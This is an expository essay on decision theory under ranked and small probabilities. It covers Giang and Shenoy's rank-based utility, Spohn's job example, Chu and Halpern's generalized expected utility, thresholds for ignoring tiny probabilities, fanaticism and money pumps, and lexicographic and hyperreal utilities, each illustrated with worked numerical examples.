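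Part of the trouble lies in her judgements. On the Mercalli scale, intensities up to 5 rattle doors, break dishes and crack weak plaster. By giving intensity 4 the pair (2, 0), she judges it exactly as bad as a gamble in which she believes the house will be completely destroyed. If ranks are read as powers of ten, that gamble has at least a 99 per cent chance of destroying the house. If broken dishes were that bad, a higher chance of destruction would make little difference. Giang and Shenoy, who don't claim that the example is realistic, use it to show that ranks require less information than expected utility and, unlike maximin, don't make the decision depend entirely on intensity 12.

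### What the axioms give up

Suppose that the firm selling the cheap inspection quotes a price of 6 but reserves the right to charge 9.5, which would be a surprise of rank 1. The offer is worth

$$\min\{0+(0,3),\;1+(0,2)\}=\min\{(0,3),(1,3)\}=(0,3),$$

so it is exactly as good as a guaranteed price of 6. Giang and Shenoy give the general form of this example. Take two neighbouring prizes that are $\sigma$ steps apart, both better than (0, 0) or with the worse one at it. If the worse prize has a rank of at least $\sigma$, a lottery between them is as good as the better prize for certain.

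Independence fails as a result. The operator prefers 6 to 9.5, but the preference disappears when each is mixed, at rank 1, with a price of 6 at rank 0. Substitution still holds because it concerns only options that were already equally good. Mixing also never reverses a preference. Of two pairs on the ladder, the better one has a left-hand number that is no larger and a right-hand number that is no smaller, and neither adding a rank nor taking a minimum reverses this ordering.

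Quasi-continuity also has a drawback. The operator who put the inspections on adjacent steps would have to treat a third inspection costing 8 as equal to one of the other two, even if the operator would rather pay 6 than 8 and 8 than 9.5. Giang and Shenoy compare the standard lotteries to a fishing net, where anything that falls between two knots has to count as equal to one of them. They think this is reasonable if "preferred" means "qualitatively preferred". The operator could rank the third inspection between the other two by spacing them further apart, but each extra step is an extra degree of surprise. If the costs are in thousands of dollars, an operator who cares about every dollar needs 3,500 steps between the two inspections.

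Strict dominance holds for outcomes that are certain, which is why the two inspections no longer tie, but it fails once there is uncertainty. Suppose that a free contract caps the bill for a worn pump at 9.5 instead of 30. Running on with the contract is worth

$$\min\{0+(0,\infty),\;1+(0,2),\;2+(\infty,0)\}=(0,2),$$

the same as without it. The contract costs nothing, saves 20.5 whenever the pump is worn and lowers the expected cost from 9.0 to about 8.0. The possibility of a crack hides the saving.

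Larger differences can vanish in the same way. Giang and Shenoy object to an axiom of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who work with an ordinal scale of possibility, because it makes a certain loss of 1,000 dollars at least as good as a gamble in which that loss and a gain of 1,000,000 are both unsurprising. Giang and Shenoy's own theory ranks the gamble higher, as most people would. But it can fail to separate this gamble from a second one, in which a *gain* of 1,000 and a *loss* of 1,000,000 are both unsurprising. If the million-dollar results are the best and worst prizes, and the smaller gain and loss lie on opposite sides of (0, 0), both gambles are worth exactly (0, 0). Yet if we pair the good results with each other and the bad results with each other, the first gamble is better in both cases. Pearl would have called at least some of these gambles ambiguous, but Giang and Shenoy's completeness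 axiom requires any two gambles to be ranked, even if only as equal.

Their order-of-magnitude reading helps to explain why. If utility runs from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best, taking the order of magnitude of each side of the expected utility formula yields the same combination of minimum and addition as the theorem. The left-hand member of a pair is then the order of the utility $u$, and the right-hand member is the order of $1-u$. In powers of ten, (0, 1) covers utilities from 0.9 to just under 0.99, and (0, 2) covers those from 0.99 to just under 0.999. The pairs therefore make very fine distinctions near 0 and 1, but everything between 0.1 and 0.9, where many ordinary gambles fall, is (0, 0). If both results are equally likely and utility is proportional to money, the two gambles above have utilities of about 0.75 and 0.25, so both are (0, 0).

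### Should you take the job?

Spohn gives a simpler illustration. Suppose you have a moderately satisfying job with tenure (J). A research institute offers you a more exciting post, which leads to tenure after five years if you do well (T). If you don't, you will have to look for another job (N). You prefer T to J and J to N, and you judge that J is as good as having no belief about whether you would end up with T or N, so J is worth (0, 0).

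The value $\tau(T)$ is the rank of failure minus the rank of success. It is positive if you believe you would succeed and negative if you believe you would fail. Taking the post is the right choice if $\tau(T)$ is positive, declining it is right if $\tau(T)$ is negative, and either is permissible if $\tau(T)$ is 0.

Your present employer now responds by letting you compete for a promotion, P, which is worth $(0,q)$ with $q$ greater than 0. If you don't get it, you keep J. Spohn concludes that you should leave exactly when

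$$\tau(T)>\min\{q,\;\tau(P)\}.$$

This follows from the theorem if you believe you will be promoted, or have no belief either way. The rank of P is then 0 and the rank of J is $\tau(P)$, so staying is worth $(0,\min\{q,\tau(P)\})$. If you believe that you will not be promoted, J has rank 0 and staying is worth (0, 0), so the correct comparison is between $\tau(T)$ and 0. The printed condition is wrong in this case. For example, if you disbelieve in your success to degree 1 and in the promotion to degree 2, the condition favors giving up a secure job worth (0, 0) for a post worth (1, 0), because −1 is greater than −2.

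Even when the condition is correct, it can disagree with expected utility. Let tenure in the new post have utility 100, the promotion 98, your present job 70, and having to look for work 0. Let your chance of success be 0.94 and your chance of promotion 0.90. Then

$$EU(\text{leave})=0.94\times100=94,$$
$$EU(\text{stay})=0.90\times98+0.10\times70=95.2,$$

and you should stay. Now convert these numbers to ranks with ε = 0.25. Failure in the new post, at 0.06, is just below ε² and has rank 2. Missing the promotion, at 0.10, has rank 1. The promotion falls short of the best outcome by 0.02 of the scale, so $q=2$. Your present job falls short by 0.30, which has rank 0 and agrees with the pair (0, 0). Since 2 is greater than min{2, 1}, the ranks advise you to leave.

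The two calculations differ in how they treat missing the promotion. You would still have your present job, so a 0.10 chance of losing 30 points lowers your expected utility by only 3 points. In the ranked calculation, the chance counts as one step and the 30-point loss as none, so the whole prospect comes out one step worse than the new post.

Spohn would not accept my conversion, or any other, as a test, because he holds that nobody yet knows how probabilities and ranks are related. He grants that rank-based advice may seem quite implausible in other examples, and suggests that our intuitions may owe too much to standard decision theory. But the problem also arises without probabilities. If you have no belief about whether you will be promoted, staying is worth (0, 0) with or without the promotion scheme. Under the theory, then, you have no reason to want the scheme, even though it can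 improve your position and can't worsen it.

Spohn himself complains that hardly anyone has applied such theories. He notes that Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin's paper on the foundations of possibility-based decisions contains no examples, and that Giang and Shenoy's contains one small one. Nobody has tried translating the many statistical and planning problems in standard decision theory textbooks into ranks to see whether the answers are sensible. Game theory is a harder case. In many games, the only equilibrium has the players choosing at random, with probabilities that leave each of them no reason to change, and Spohn doesn't see what such an equilibrium could be in terms of ranks. He also finds proofs of what follows from the new axioms but little debate about whether anyone *ought* to obey them.

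### From utility to obligation

Spohn has since looked for an application in the logic of obligation (deontic logic), where Pearl had already explained "ought" in terms of expected utility. *Defeasible normative reasoning* (2020) distinguishes purely normative obligations, which hold whatever the facts are, much as some things are valuable in themselves, from fact-regarding obligations, which also depend on what one believes about the situation. Spohn represents both with ranking functions, and proposes adding the purely normative ranks to the ranks of disbelief to get the ranks for fact-regarding obligations. A state that violates a norm to degree 1 and would be surprising to degree 2 gets a total of 3. Giang and Shenoy's formula also starts by adding a degree of surprise to a degree of badness, although Spohn's normative ranks measure only how bad things are.

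Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, returns to Giang and Shenoy's theory, which he describes as the only proposal so far for extending ranking theory to decisions. He modifies it to connect it with the logic of conditional obligations, and argues that the result advances that logic and can inform legal theory. This partly answers his complaint about missing applications, though he says the modification still deserves investigation.

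### How little an expectation needs

Giang and Shenoy's formula looks like expected utility with different operations, and one might take the resemblance as a point in its favour. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, show that it counts for very little. They define a generalized expected utility in which degrees of plausibility and utility can be anything from numbers to labels such as "likely" and "terrible". An operation ⊗ combines a plausibility with a utility, and an operation ⊕ combines the results:

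$$GEU(a)=\bigoplus_{x}\;Pl(\text{act } a \text{ yields utility } x)\otimes x.$$

They require only that the order and grouping of terms under ⊕ not matter, that combining a utility with complete certainty not change it, and that the final values preserve the given comparisons between utilities. Ordinary expected utility uses + and ×, while Giang and Shenoy's theory uses the minimum and +, with rank 0 as complete certainty.

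Chu and Halpern then prove that every preference relation on acts maximizes some generalized expected utility, even if it is incomplete or cyclic. In a proof of only a few lines, they treat each outcome as its own utility and each set of states as its own plausibility. The operation ⊗ pairs a set of states with an outcome, and ⊕ collects the pairs into one set. The "expected utility" of an act is then a list of what it yields in each state, which is the act itself. They then order these lists as the person already orders the acts. An operator therefore maximizes generalized expected utility even if she prefers the expensive inspection to the cheap one, the cheap one to running on, and running on to the expensive one.

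Chu and Halpern regard this generality as an advantage, because they wanted a common framework for studying decision rules, not a case for any one rule. *Great Expectations. Part II* asks which rules fit the framework when the person's beliefs and utilities must be left unchanged. Maximin fits, with ⊕ taken as the minimum and impossible events ignored. A rule fits if and only if it ranks guaranteed utilities correctly and treats two acts alike whenever they give each utility the same plausibility. David Schmeidler's rule for non-additive probabilities fails this test. Suppose there are three states, and you are certain that state 1 or state 2 will occur but have zero degree of belief in either alone. An act that pays 1, 2 and 3 in the three states and an act that pays 3, 2 and 1 both give each payoff a degree of belief of zero. Schmeidler's rule values the first act at 1 and the second at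 2, because it uses the degree of belief that one will get *at least* a given amount. If the beliefs and utilities may be replaced with others in the same order, almost every rule fits, including Schmeidler's.

The framework covers only single decisions. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) adds axioms for sequential decisions, including one on how plausibilities combine when one lottery leads to another. Giang and Shenoy's reduction axiom already specifies this for ranks.

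Generalized expected utilities therefore differ in how their operations behave. Chu and Halpern match each of Savage's postulates with a constraint on those operations. When ⊕ is the minimum, the sure-thing principle fails, as it did in the order-of-magnitude calculation. The free contract for the pump would be worth having if a crack cost nothing, even though a crack costs the same with or without the contract.

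## What happens to small probabilities?

A crack is the least likely state of the pump, but it contributes the most to the expected cost of keeping the pump running. Expected utility weights the cost of a crack by its probability, while the rank calculation counts that cost only if it is large enough to make up for the crack's rank. Some philosophers defend a simpler policy of ignoring every probability below a threshold. The table compares these methods as the cost of a crack changes, using a threshold of 0.01.

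| Cost of a crack | Cost times probability | Order of cost minus rank | Contribution with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 7,500 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0 |

Wear contributes 1.5, which has order 0, to the expected cost. A crack that costs 50 therefore barely changes the expected cost and doesn't change the rank calculation. If a crack costs 1,500 or more, expected utility and ranks both favor the cheap inspection. An operator who uses the threshold keeps running the pump even if a crack would cost 1,500,000.

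For a single unlikely state, ranks look like a sensible compromise. They work much less well when there are many unlikely states.

### A thousand small faults

Suppose a larger machine can develop any one of a thousand faults, but never two at once. Each fault has a probability of 0.0005 and costs 500 to repair. The probability that some fault occurs is 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, so the expected repair bill is 250. An insurer offers to pay for any repair in full for a premium of 5. Anyone who goes by expected cost should buy this cover, and should still buy it at a premium of 200.

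In the rank calculation, each fault has rank 3 and a cost of order 2, so its contribution has order −1, and so does the total. The premium has the higher order, 0, so the operator refuses the cover.

The calculation is right about any one fault, since nobody should pay 5 to avoid an expected cost of 0.25. But it is wrong about the whole machine because it uses the largest contribution instead of the sum. Another 500 faults would raise the expected bill to 375 without changing the advice.

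The advice also depends on how finely the operator lists the faults. The operator could group them by component, add up the probabilities within each group, and only then convert the totals to ranks.

| Items on the list | Probability of each | Rank | Order of contribution | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single faults | 0.0005 | 3 | −1 | Refuse the cover |
| 100 groups of 10 | 0.005 | 2 | 0 | Tie |
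| 10 groups of 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | Buy the cover |
| "Some fault" | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Buy the cover |

The machine is the same in every row. An operator who knows the probabilities can avoid the mistake by adding them before rounding, but one who knows only the ranks can't. If each fault has rank 3, "some fault" also has rank 3, because a disjunction takes the lowest rank among its parts. On Goldszmidt and Pearl's scale, this operator would very strongly believe that the machine is sound, although it is as likely as not to have a fault.

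Treating ε as infinitesimal explains this error but doesn't remove it. Write each probability as 0.5ε³ and each repair cost as 5/ε², which gives the machine's figures at ε = 0.1. The expected bill is then

$$1{,}000\times0.5\varepsilon^3\times\frac{5}{\varepsilon^2}=2{,}500\,\varepsilon.$$

This is less than the premium only if ε is below 0.002, so the advice to refuse is correct only for machines below that limit. The operator's machine has an ε of 0.1, which is 50 times that limit.

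Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, call the assumption behind the problem negligibility. If A, B and C are mutually exclusive and A is more plausible than either B or C alone, negligibility makes A more plausible than "B or C". Probability instead obeys an additivity principle, by which adding the same separate possibility to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. Dubois and Fargier prove that a complete and transitive ordering can satisfy both principles only if no two possible states are equally plausible, except perhaps among the three least plausible. An ordering that satisfies both therefore cannot represent a machine with a thousand equally likely faults.

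Some numerical probabilities do behave like ranks. Dubois and Fargier call probabilities "big-stepped" if each state is more probable than all the less probable states put together. The pump's probabilities are big-stepped, because 0.945 is greater than 0.05 + 0.005, and 0.05 is greater than 0.005. The machine's aren't, because the faultless state and the combined faults each have a probability of 0.5.

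Even when probabilities are big-stepped, the rank calculation can lead to a bad decision once costs are included. Suppose the machine has only 400 possible faults, each as likely and as expensive as before. The faultless state now has a probability of 0.8, against 0.2 for all the faults together. These probabilities are big-stepped, since the faults are equally likely and the definition requires nothing more. The expected bill is 100, yet the rank calculation still gives order −1 and the operator still turns down cover that costs 5.

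### The lottery paradox

Small probabilities that add up to a large one also cause a puzzle about belief, the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one of which must win, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. If a probability above 0.99 is enough for belief, you should believe of each ticket that it will lose. If you should also believe whatever follows from your beliefs taken together, you should believe that every ticket will lose, even though you know that one will win.

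One solution is to give up the principle that beliefs combine. Ranks keep that principle, but as a result they don't let small probabilities accumulate. Goldszmidt and Pearl consider this an acceptable tradeoff because everyday reasoning seldom involves long chains of inference. Their defense doesn't apply to the thousand faults, where the operator makes only one inference, from the separate faults to "some fault". That inference fails because there are so many faults.

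Spohn takes the paradox as a further reason not to read ranks as rounded probabilities. He grants that the analogy can be helpful but calls it "very misleading". He recommends developing the two theories separately until someone finds a convincing account of how they are related. Hannes Leitgeb has proposed an account, but it makes a person's beliefs depend on how that person divides up the possibilities, which Spohn finds intolerable.

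On Spohn's view, the operator should not have turned 0.0005 into rank 3. An operator who would not be surprised by a breakdown gives "some fault" rank 0, so at least one of the faults must also have rank 0. If the operator has no reason to single out any fault, all thousand have rank 0, and the cover is worth buying. The same reasoning removes the contradiction in the lottery. Some ticket must win and all the tickets are alike, so each has rank 0 and you don't believe that yours will lose.

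But these ranks are a poor guide to buying a ticket. Suppose that a ticket costs 1 and the prize is 500. Winning has rank 0, so it contributes a gain of order 2, while the price has order 0. The ticket looks like a bargain, although its expected prize is only 0.5. Giving each ticket a high rank would show that its chance of winning is small, which rank 0 doesn't, but it would leave out how the chances add up. Keeping ranks separate from probabilities doesn't settle which the buyer should act on.

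### The case for a threshold

Under the rank calculation, an unlikely state drops out when its stakes are modest. People who favor a threshold want to ignore it even when its stakes are enormous, because expected utility can then give strange advice. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal is almost certain this is a lie. But if he values happy days in proportion to their number and gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the offer is worth a million happy days. If he is more skeptical, the stranger can promise more.

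Fanaticism is the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is and however tiny a probability is, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the guaranteed outcome. Someone who maximizes expected utility must accept this view if utility has no upper limit.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, challenges the defense of fanaticism that maximizing expected utility does best in the long run. In Kosonen's example, Satan repeatedly offers humanity a gamble. If humanity loses, everyone suffers for fifty years, and if it wins, Satan creates a vast number of happy planets. The reward is so large that the gamble has positive expected value, but winning is so unlikely that humanity will almost certainly lose every time until life on Earth ends. Refusing is therefore the policy that is almost certain to turn out best.

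About three centuries ago, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring such chances as a response to the St. Petersburg game. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2^n$ dollars if this takes $n$ tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the expected payment, so the total is infinite.

Kosonen collects particular thresholds that later writers proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, since reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of fifty tails in a row. The St. Petersburg game is worth about 13 dollars with Buffon's threshold and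 about 50 dollars with Monton's.

Monton argues that people ought to ignore chances below a threshold that each person sets. Kosonen finds a personal threshold reasonable for private choices but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is better, not which one somebody prefers. N. J. J. Smith makes the weaker claim that ignoring small chances is permissible. His *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) mainly concerns the Pasadena game, whose expected value has no definite sum because adding the terms in a different order gives a different total. Ignoring small probabilities leaves a finite number of terms, and so a single total. On his view, the threshold may vary with the situation, and it may not apply at all to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

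A threshold also affects cheap and harmless bets. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who exclude a state from consideration will refuse any bet on it, because they have given it probability zero. Ranks avoid this objection unless the rank is infinite. If cracks have rank 2, a bet that costs 6 and pays 15,000 if there is a crack has a gain of order 4 − 2 = 2 and a price of order 0, so the operator should take it.

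### Which probabilities are small?

Anyone who ignores outcomes with small probabilities must decide how finely to divide the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an offer of a one-half probability of ten years of happy life. If "ten years of happy life" is one outcome, its probability is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If each way is a separate outcome, ignoring them all makes the offer worth nothing. The thousand faults raise the same difficulty. With a threshold of 0.001, an operator who lists the faults separately ignores them all, but one who groups them as "some fault" does not.

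One natural fix is to count outcomes as different only if one is better than the other. The thousand faults all cost 500, so they become a single outcome with a probability of 0.5. But if every repair bill is slightly different, they become a thousand outcomes again, and every one of them can fall below the threshold. A ranking function avoids this because dividing a proposition of rank 0 into finer possibilities always leaves at least one of them with rank 0. Partitions therefore cause trouble only when someone derives the ranks from probabilities instead of starting with ranks.

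Thresholds can also violate strict dominance. A free ticket that pays 1,000,000 in a state with a probability below the threshold looks no better than no ticket. Monton suggests adding dominance as a separate rule, and one could also use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Kosonen shows that tie-breaking isn't enough. Her example uses a threshold of 0.03 and payments in dollars.

| Option | State 1 (0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
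|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

B is better than A in state 2 and equal to it in every other state. Under A, a payment of 100 has a probability of 0.01, so the rule ignores it and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. A is then worth 0.5 × 10 / 0.99, or about 5.05. Under B, a payment of 100 has a probability of 0.02, which is also too small to count, so B is worth 0.49 × 10 / 0.98 = 5. The values are not tied, so the rule selects A. This happens because improving the payment in state 2 moves it into the group that the rule ignores.

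Ignoring unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes avoids this result but can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the threshold is 0.02. Option A pays 1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays 10, and C pays 1,000 on the number 1 and 1 otherwise. Kosonen compares the options in pairs, treating numbers as one state if each option in the pair pays the same on all of them.

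- A is better than B, because the state in which A pays 1,000 has a probability of 0.02, just enough to count.
- B is better than C, because the number 1 on its own has a probability of only 0.01.
- C is better than A, because the numbers 1 and 2 are now separate states, each too unlikely to count, and otherwise C pays 1 while A pays nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version called tail discounting. It arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best and uses the extreme ones only to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the total probability of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. This version satisfies strict dominance. It also handles the thousand faults, even if every bill is different, because it adds up the probabilities before comparing them with the threshold, which ranks do not do. The total probability of a bill of about 500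 or more is 0.5.

### Risks that come one at a time

Adding up the probabilities within one decision doesn't help if each risk comes up in a separate decision. Suppose the insurer sells separate policies for the thousand faults, one a day, at 0.01 each. Each policy is worth 0.25, but an operator with a threshold of 0.001 refuses every one because each fault has a probability of only 0.0005. After a thousand refusals, the operator has saved 10 and faces an expected repair bill of 250.

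Yoaav Isaacs raised an objection about sequences of choices in 2016. Smith and Monton replied that one should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Their reply works for the policies, because the combined probability of the faults is far above the threshold. However, it leaves open which choices count as relevantly similar.

The same reply makes the problem worse for ranks. If the operator considers each policy separately, it is worth buying, because the fault contributes a cost of order −1 and the price has order −2. If the operator evaluates all thousand policies together, the total price is 10, which has order 1, but the faults still contribute a cost of only order −1, so the operator refuses to buy the policies.

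The risks may also fall on different people. Suppose a project exposes each of a million people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Under Buffon's threshold, each person can ignore the risk, but about ten will die. Kosonen accepts this mismatch in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* and uses it to reject the principle that a prospect better for each person is better overall.

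Evaluating choices together doesn't answer every objection. Kosonen also describes a money pump aimed at people who violate independence. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each condition of expected utility with a pump of this kind.

A gamble offers an even chance of gaining one dollar or losing a million. Anyone with a sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would rather have nothing. Now compare two packages, G and N, that each give a dollar with probability 0.98. With the remaining probability of 0.02, G gives the gamble and N gives nothing. G therefore gives a dollar with probability 0.99 and loses a million with probability 0.01. If probabilities below 0.02 are ignored, the loss doesn't count, so G is worth $0.99 and N is worth $0.98. Someone with this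 threshold prefers G to N, even though they prefer nothing to the gamble, and would do so however large the loss was.

The pump works as follows:

1. You already own G. A dealer offers to replace it with a copy of G that pays half a cent less in every case.
2. If you decline and then find yourself facing the gamble, the dealer will let you exchange it for nothing. You know that you would accept.
3. Declining therefore amounts to choosing N. You prefer G to N, even with half a cent less, so you accept the dealer's first offer.
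4. You now own a worse copy of G, although you could have kept the original by refusing both offers.

You could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to refuse the exchange and sticking to that plan. Kosonen rejects this solution because you would then have to keep an even chance of losing a million when you could instead be sure of losing nothing. Kosonen (2024) returns to the problem in *Probability discounting and money pumps* and concludes that this pump makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible.

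The argument assumes that you expect to choose rationally later even if you choose irrationally now. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct a money pump that doesn't need this assumption, but it applies to people who care whether they know the odds, not to people who use thresholds. A defender of thresholds can therefore still question the assumption in Kosonen's version.

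This pump doesn't work against an agent who uses ranks. A loss of a million has order 6 and a probability of 0.01 has rank 2, so the loss contributes order 4 and N is clearly better than G. In Giang and Shenoy's theory, mixing can turn a preference into indifference but can't reverse it, and Kosonen's pump requires a reversal.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of treating small probabilities has a serious drawback. They imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 of them, your ticket is good for $10^{50{,}000}$ years and has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working,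 so you will almost certainly die that night.

They prove that a theory must have at least one of these properties:

- Timidity: for some payoff, no increase in its size, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any certain payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff is so large that having it with that probability is better.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

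The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a guaranteed payoff. If the theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of slight falls can reduce the probability from 1 to any positive value. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

A person with a threshold is timid but may not be very cautious. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would accept the devil's first 9,205 offers, which would leave you with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night. To stop while you still had an even chance, you would need a threshold of about one half, which would mean ignoring most of the risks that matter in ordinary life.

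Pearl's rule and Wilson's calculus are reckless if the order of utility has no limit. A chance of rank $k$ is better than a certain payoff of order $i$ if its own payoff has order $i+k+1$ or more. The devil's final ticket has a payoff of order 50,000 and a rank of 21, so its order is 49,979, far better than one certain year. If the rank of Pascal's stranger telling the truth is finite, however high, the stranger can offset it with a bigger promise. Both rules let high stakes offset a high rank, which keeps them from ignoring an expensive crack but also makes them reckless.

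Giang and Shenoy's theory, by contrast, avoids fanaticism because it measures every prize against a fixed best and a fixed worst. Suppose one prize is worth (0, 0). A gamble that yields the best prize with rank 1, and the worst prize otherwise, is worth (1, 0), which is lower. Making the best prize better can't make the gamble preferable as long as the other prize stays at (0, 0). An upper limit on utility has a similar effect within expected utility theory.

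Timidity also has strange consequences. Suppose that, on a timid theory, a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives is not better than a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas move from the 0.1 chance to the 0.099 chance in small steps. The first step leads to a gamble that saves 10,000 lives with a probability of 0.099 and 999 lives with a probability of 0.001. This looks much better than the original chance. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one life from the smaller. After a thousand steps, the gamble saves a vast number of lives with a probability of 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this last gamble is better than the original chance, and the timid theory is wrong.

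A timid theory can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose that people may exist in a distant galaxy, and that nothing we do affects whether they do. We can either create a few happy lives with a tiny probability, or create a trillion times as many with a probability a trillion times greater. The second option seems obviously better, but a timid theory may fail to rank it higher if the distant people would exist in just the cases where the larger project would succeed. The larger project would then add lives only to a total that is already large, while the smaller project would slightly raise the probability that any lives exist at all.

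Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories also conflict with plausible dominance principles, and that these theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite payoff. They therefore don't conclude that recklessness is acceptable.

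## Do infinitesimal or infinite values avoid the losses?

Ordinary utilities are real numbers, so no outcome can have infinite value. This excludes some preferences that people sincerely hold. Suppose a patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her immediately. She prefers a long life to a few weeks, and a few weeks to immediate death. The computer scientist Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, argues that we can't simply call her irrational if she would choose the operation however small its chance of success.

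Expected utility doesn't allow her that preference. Let the utilities of a long life, a few weeks and immediate death be $L$, $W$ and $D$, and let λ be the probability of success. The operation is then worse than doing nothing whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{W-D}{L-D}.$$

Both differences are positive real numbers, so some positive chance of success is always too small. If $L$ is 1,000,000, $W$ is 1 and $D$ is 0, any chance below one in a million is too small. A higher $L$ lowers this limit but can't bring it to zero.

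Quantities raise the same problem. If every cured headache is worth $h$ and a saved life is worth $L$, any number of cures above $L/h$ outweighs the life. We could avoid this by supposing that the value of each further cure shrinks fast enough that the total never reaches $L$. But a small enough chance of saving the life would still be worth less than curing one headache. To rank even that chance above the cure, we have to give up continuity, which requires some gamble between the best and worst of three options to be worse than the middle one.

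### Values in tiers

The patient could compare her options by their chance of a long life and consider everything else only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Melvin Hausner studied such utilities in 1954, and Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, derived them directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

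Herzberg assumes that the top outcome is "incommensurably preferable" to the others, meaning that any positive chance of it, whatever happens otherwise, is better than getting one of the others for certain. He keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, but requires continuity only among the lesser outcomes. He proves that preferences meet these conditions exactly when they follow a lexicographic order of utilities. With one top outcome, an option that gives it with probability $p$, and otherwise a lesser lottery with ordinary utility $u$, has the pair $(p,\,(1-p)u)$ as its utility.

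| Option | Pair | As a single number |
|---|---|---|
| No operation | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Operation: 0.1 chance of a long life, otherwise death | (0.1, 0) | 0.1$w$ |
| Operation: 0.1 chance of a long life, otherwise a few weeks | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1$w$ + 0.9 |

The second operation is best and having no operation is worst. The last column gives the same ranking by setting the utility of a long life to $w$, a number larger than every real number. Abraham Robinson rigorously defined such nonstandard numbers in the 1960s. His hyperreal numbers include the reals, infinite numbers such as $w$, and infinitesimals such as $1/w$. They obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so $w+1$ is larger than $w$, and $w/2$ is smaller.

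These utilities violate only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, continuity. They also satisfy the sure-thing principle and strict dominance, because we can still add up the differences between two acts state by state, and a better outcome adds something positive even if it is better only in the lower tier.

Hyperreal utilities also keep the leading digits that ranks discard. When we wrote the pump's figures in terms of ε, the expected cost was 1.5 + 0.75/ε for running on, 9.5 for the expensive inspection and 6 for the cheap one. If ε is infinitesimal, running on is infinitely worse than either inspection, and the cheap inspection is better than the expensive one by 3.5, so the two no longer tie. However, the operator has to supply every figure that expected utility would need, and also judge which ones are infinitely large or small. Treating ε as infinitesimal would be wrong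 for the operator's own pump, whose ε is 0.1.

### Probabilities in tiers

Probabilities can have tiers too. In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel introduced lexicographic probability systems, which are sequences of ordinary probability measures. One compares acts by their expected utility under the first measure, uses the second only if they tie, and so on.

Suppose the operator's first measure gives a meteorite strike on the pump a probability of zero, so that a free insurance policy against meteorites is worth the same as no policy. A second measure that gives the strike a positive probability breaks the tie in favor of the policy. The operator can thus treat the strike as infinitely unlikely without ruling it out.

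Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, compares these systems with probabilities that may be infinitesimal. He counts two representations as equivalent if they rank all real-valued payoffs in the same way. With finitely many states, every lexicographic system has an equivalent nonstandard probability, and the reverse is also true. To convert a sequence of measures $\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, one chooses any positive infinitesimal ε and forms

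$$(1-\varepsilon-\dots-\varepsilon^k)\,\mu_0+\varepsilon\mu_1+\dots+\varepsilon^k\mu_k.$$

Each measure then has infinitesimal weight compared with the one before it. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond derives a similar equivalence from axioms about behavior in decision trees.

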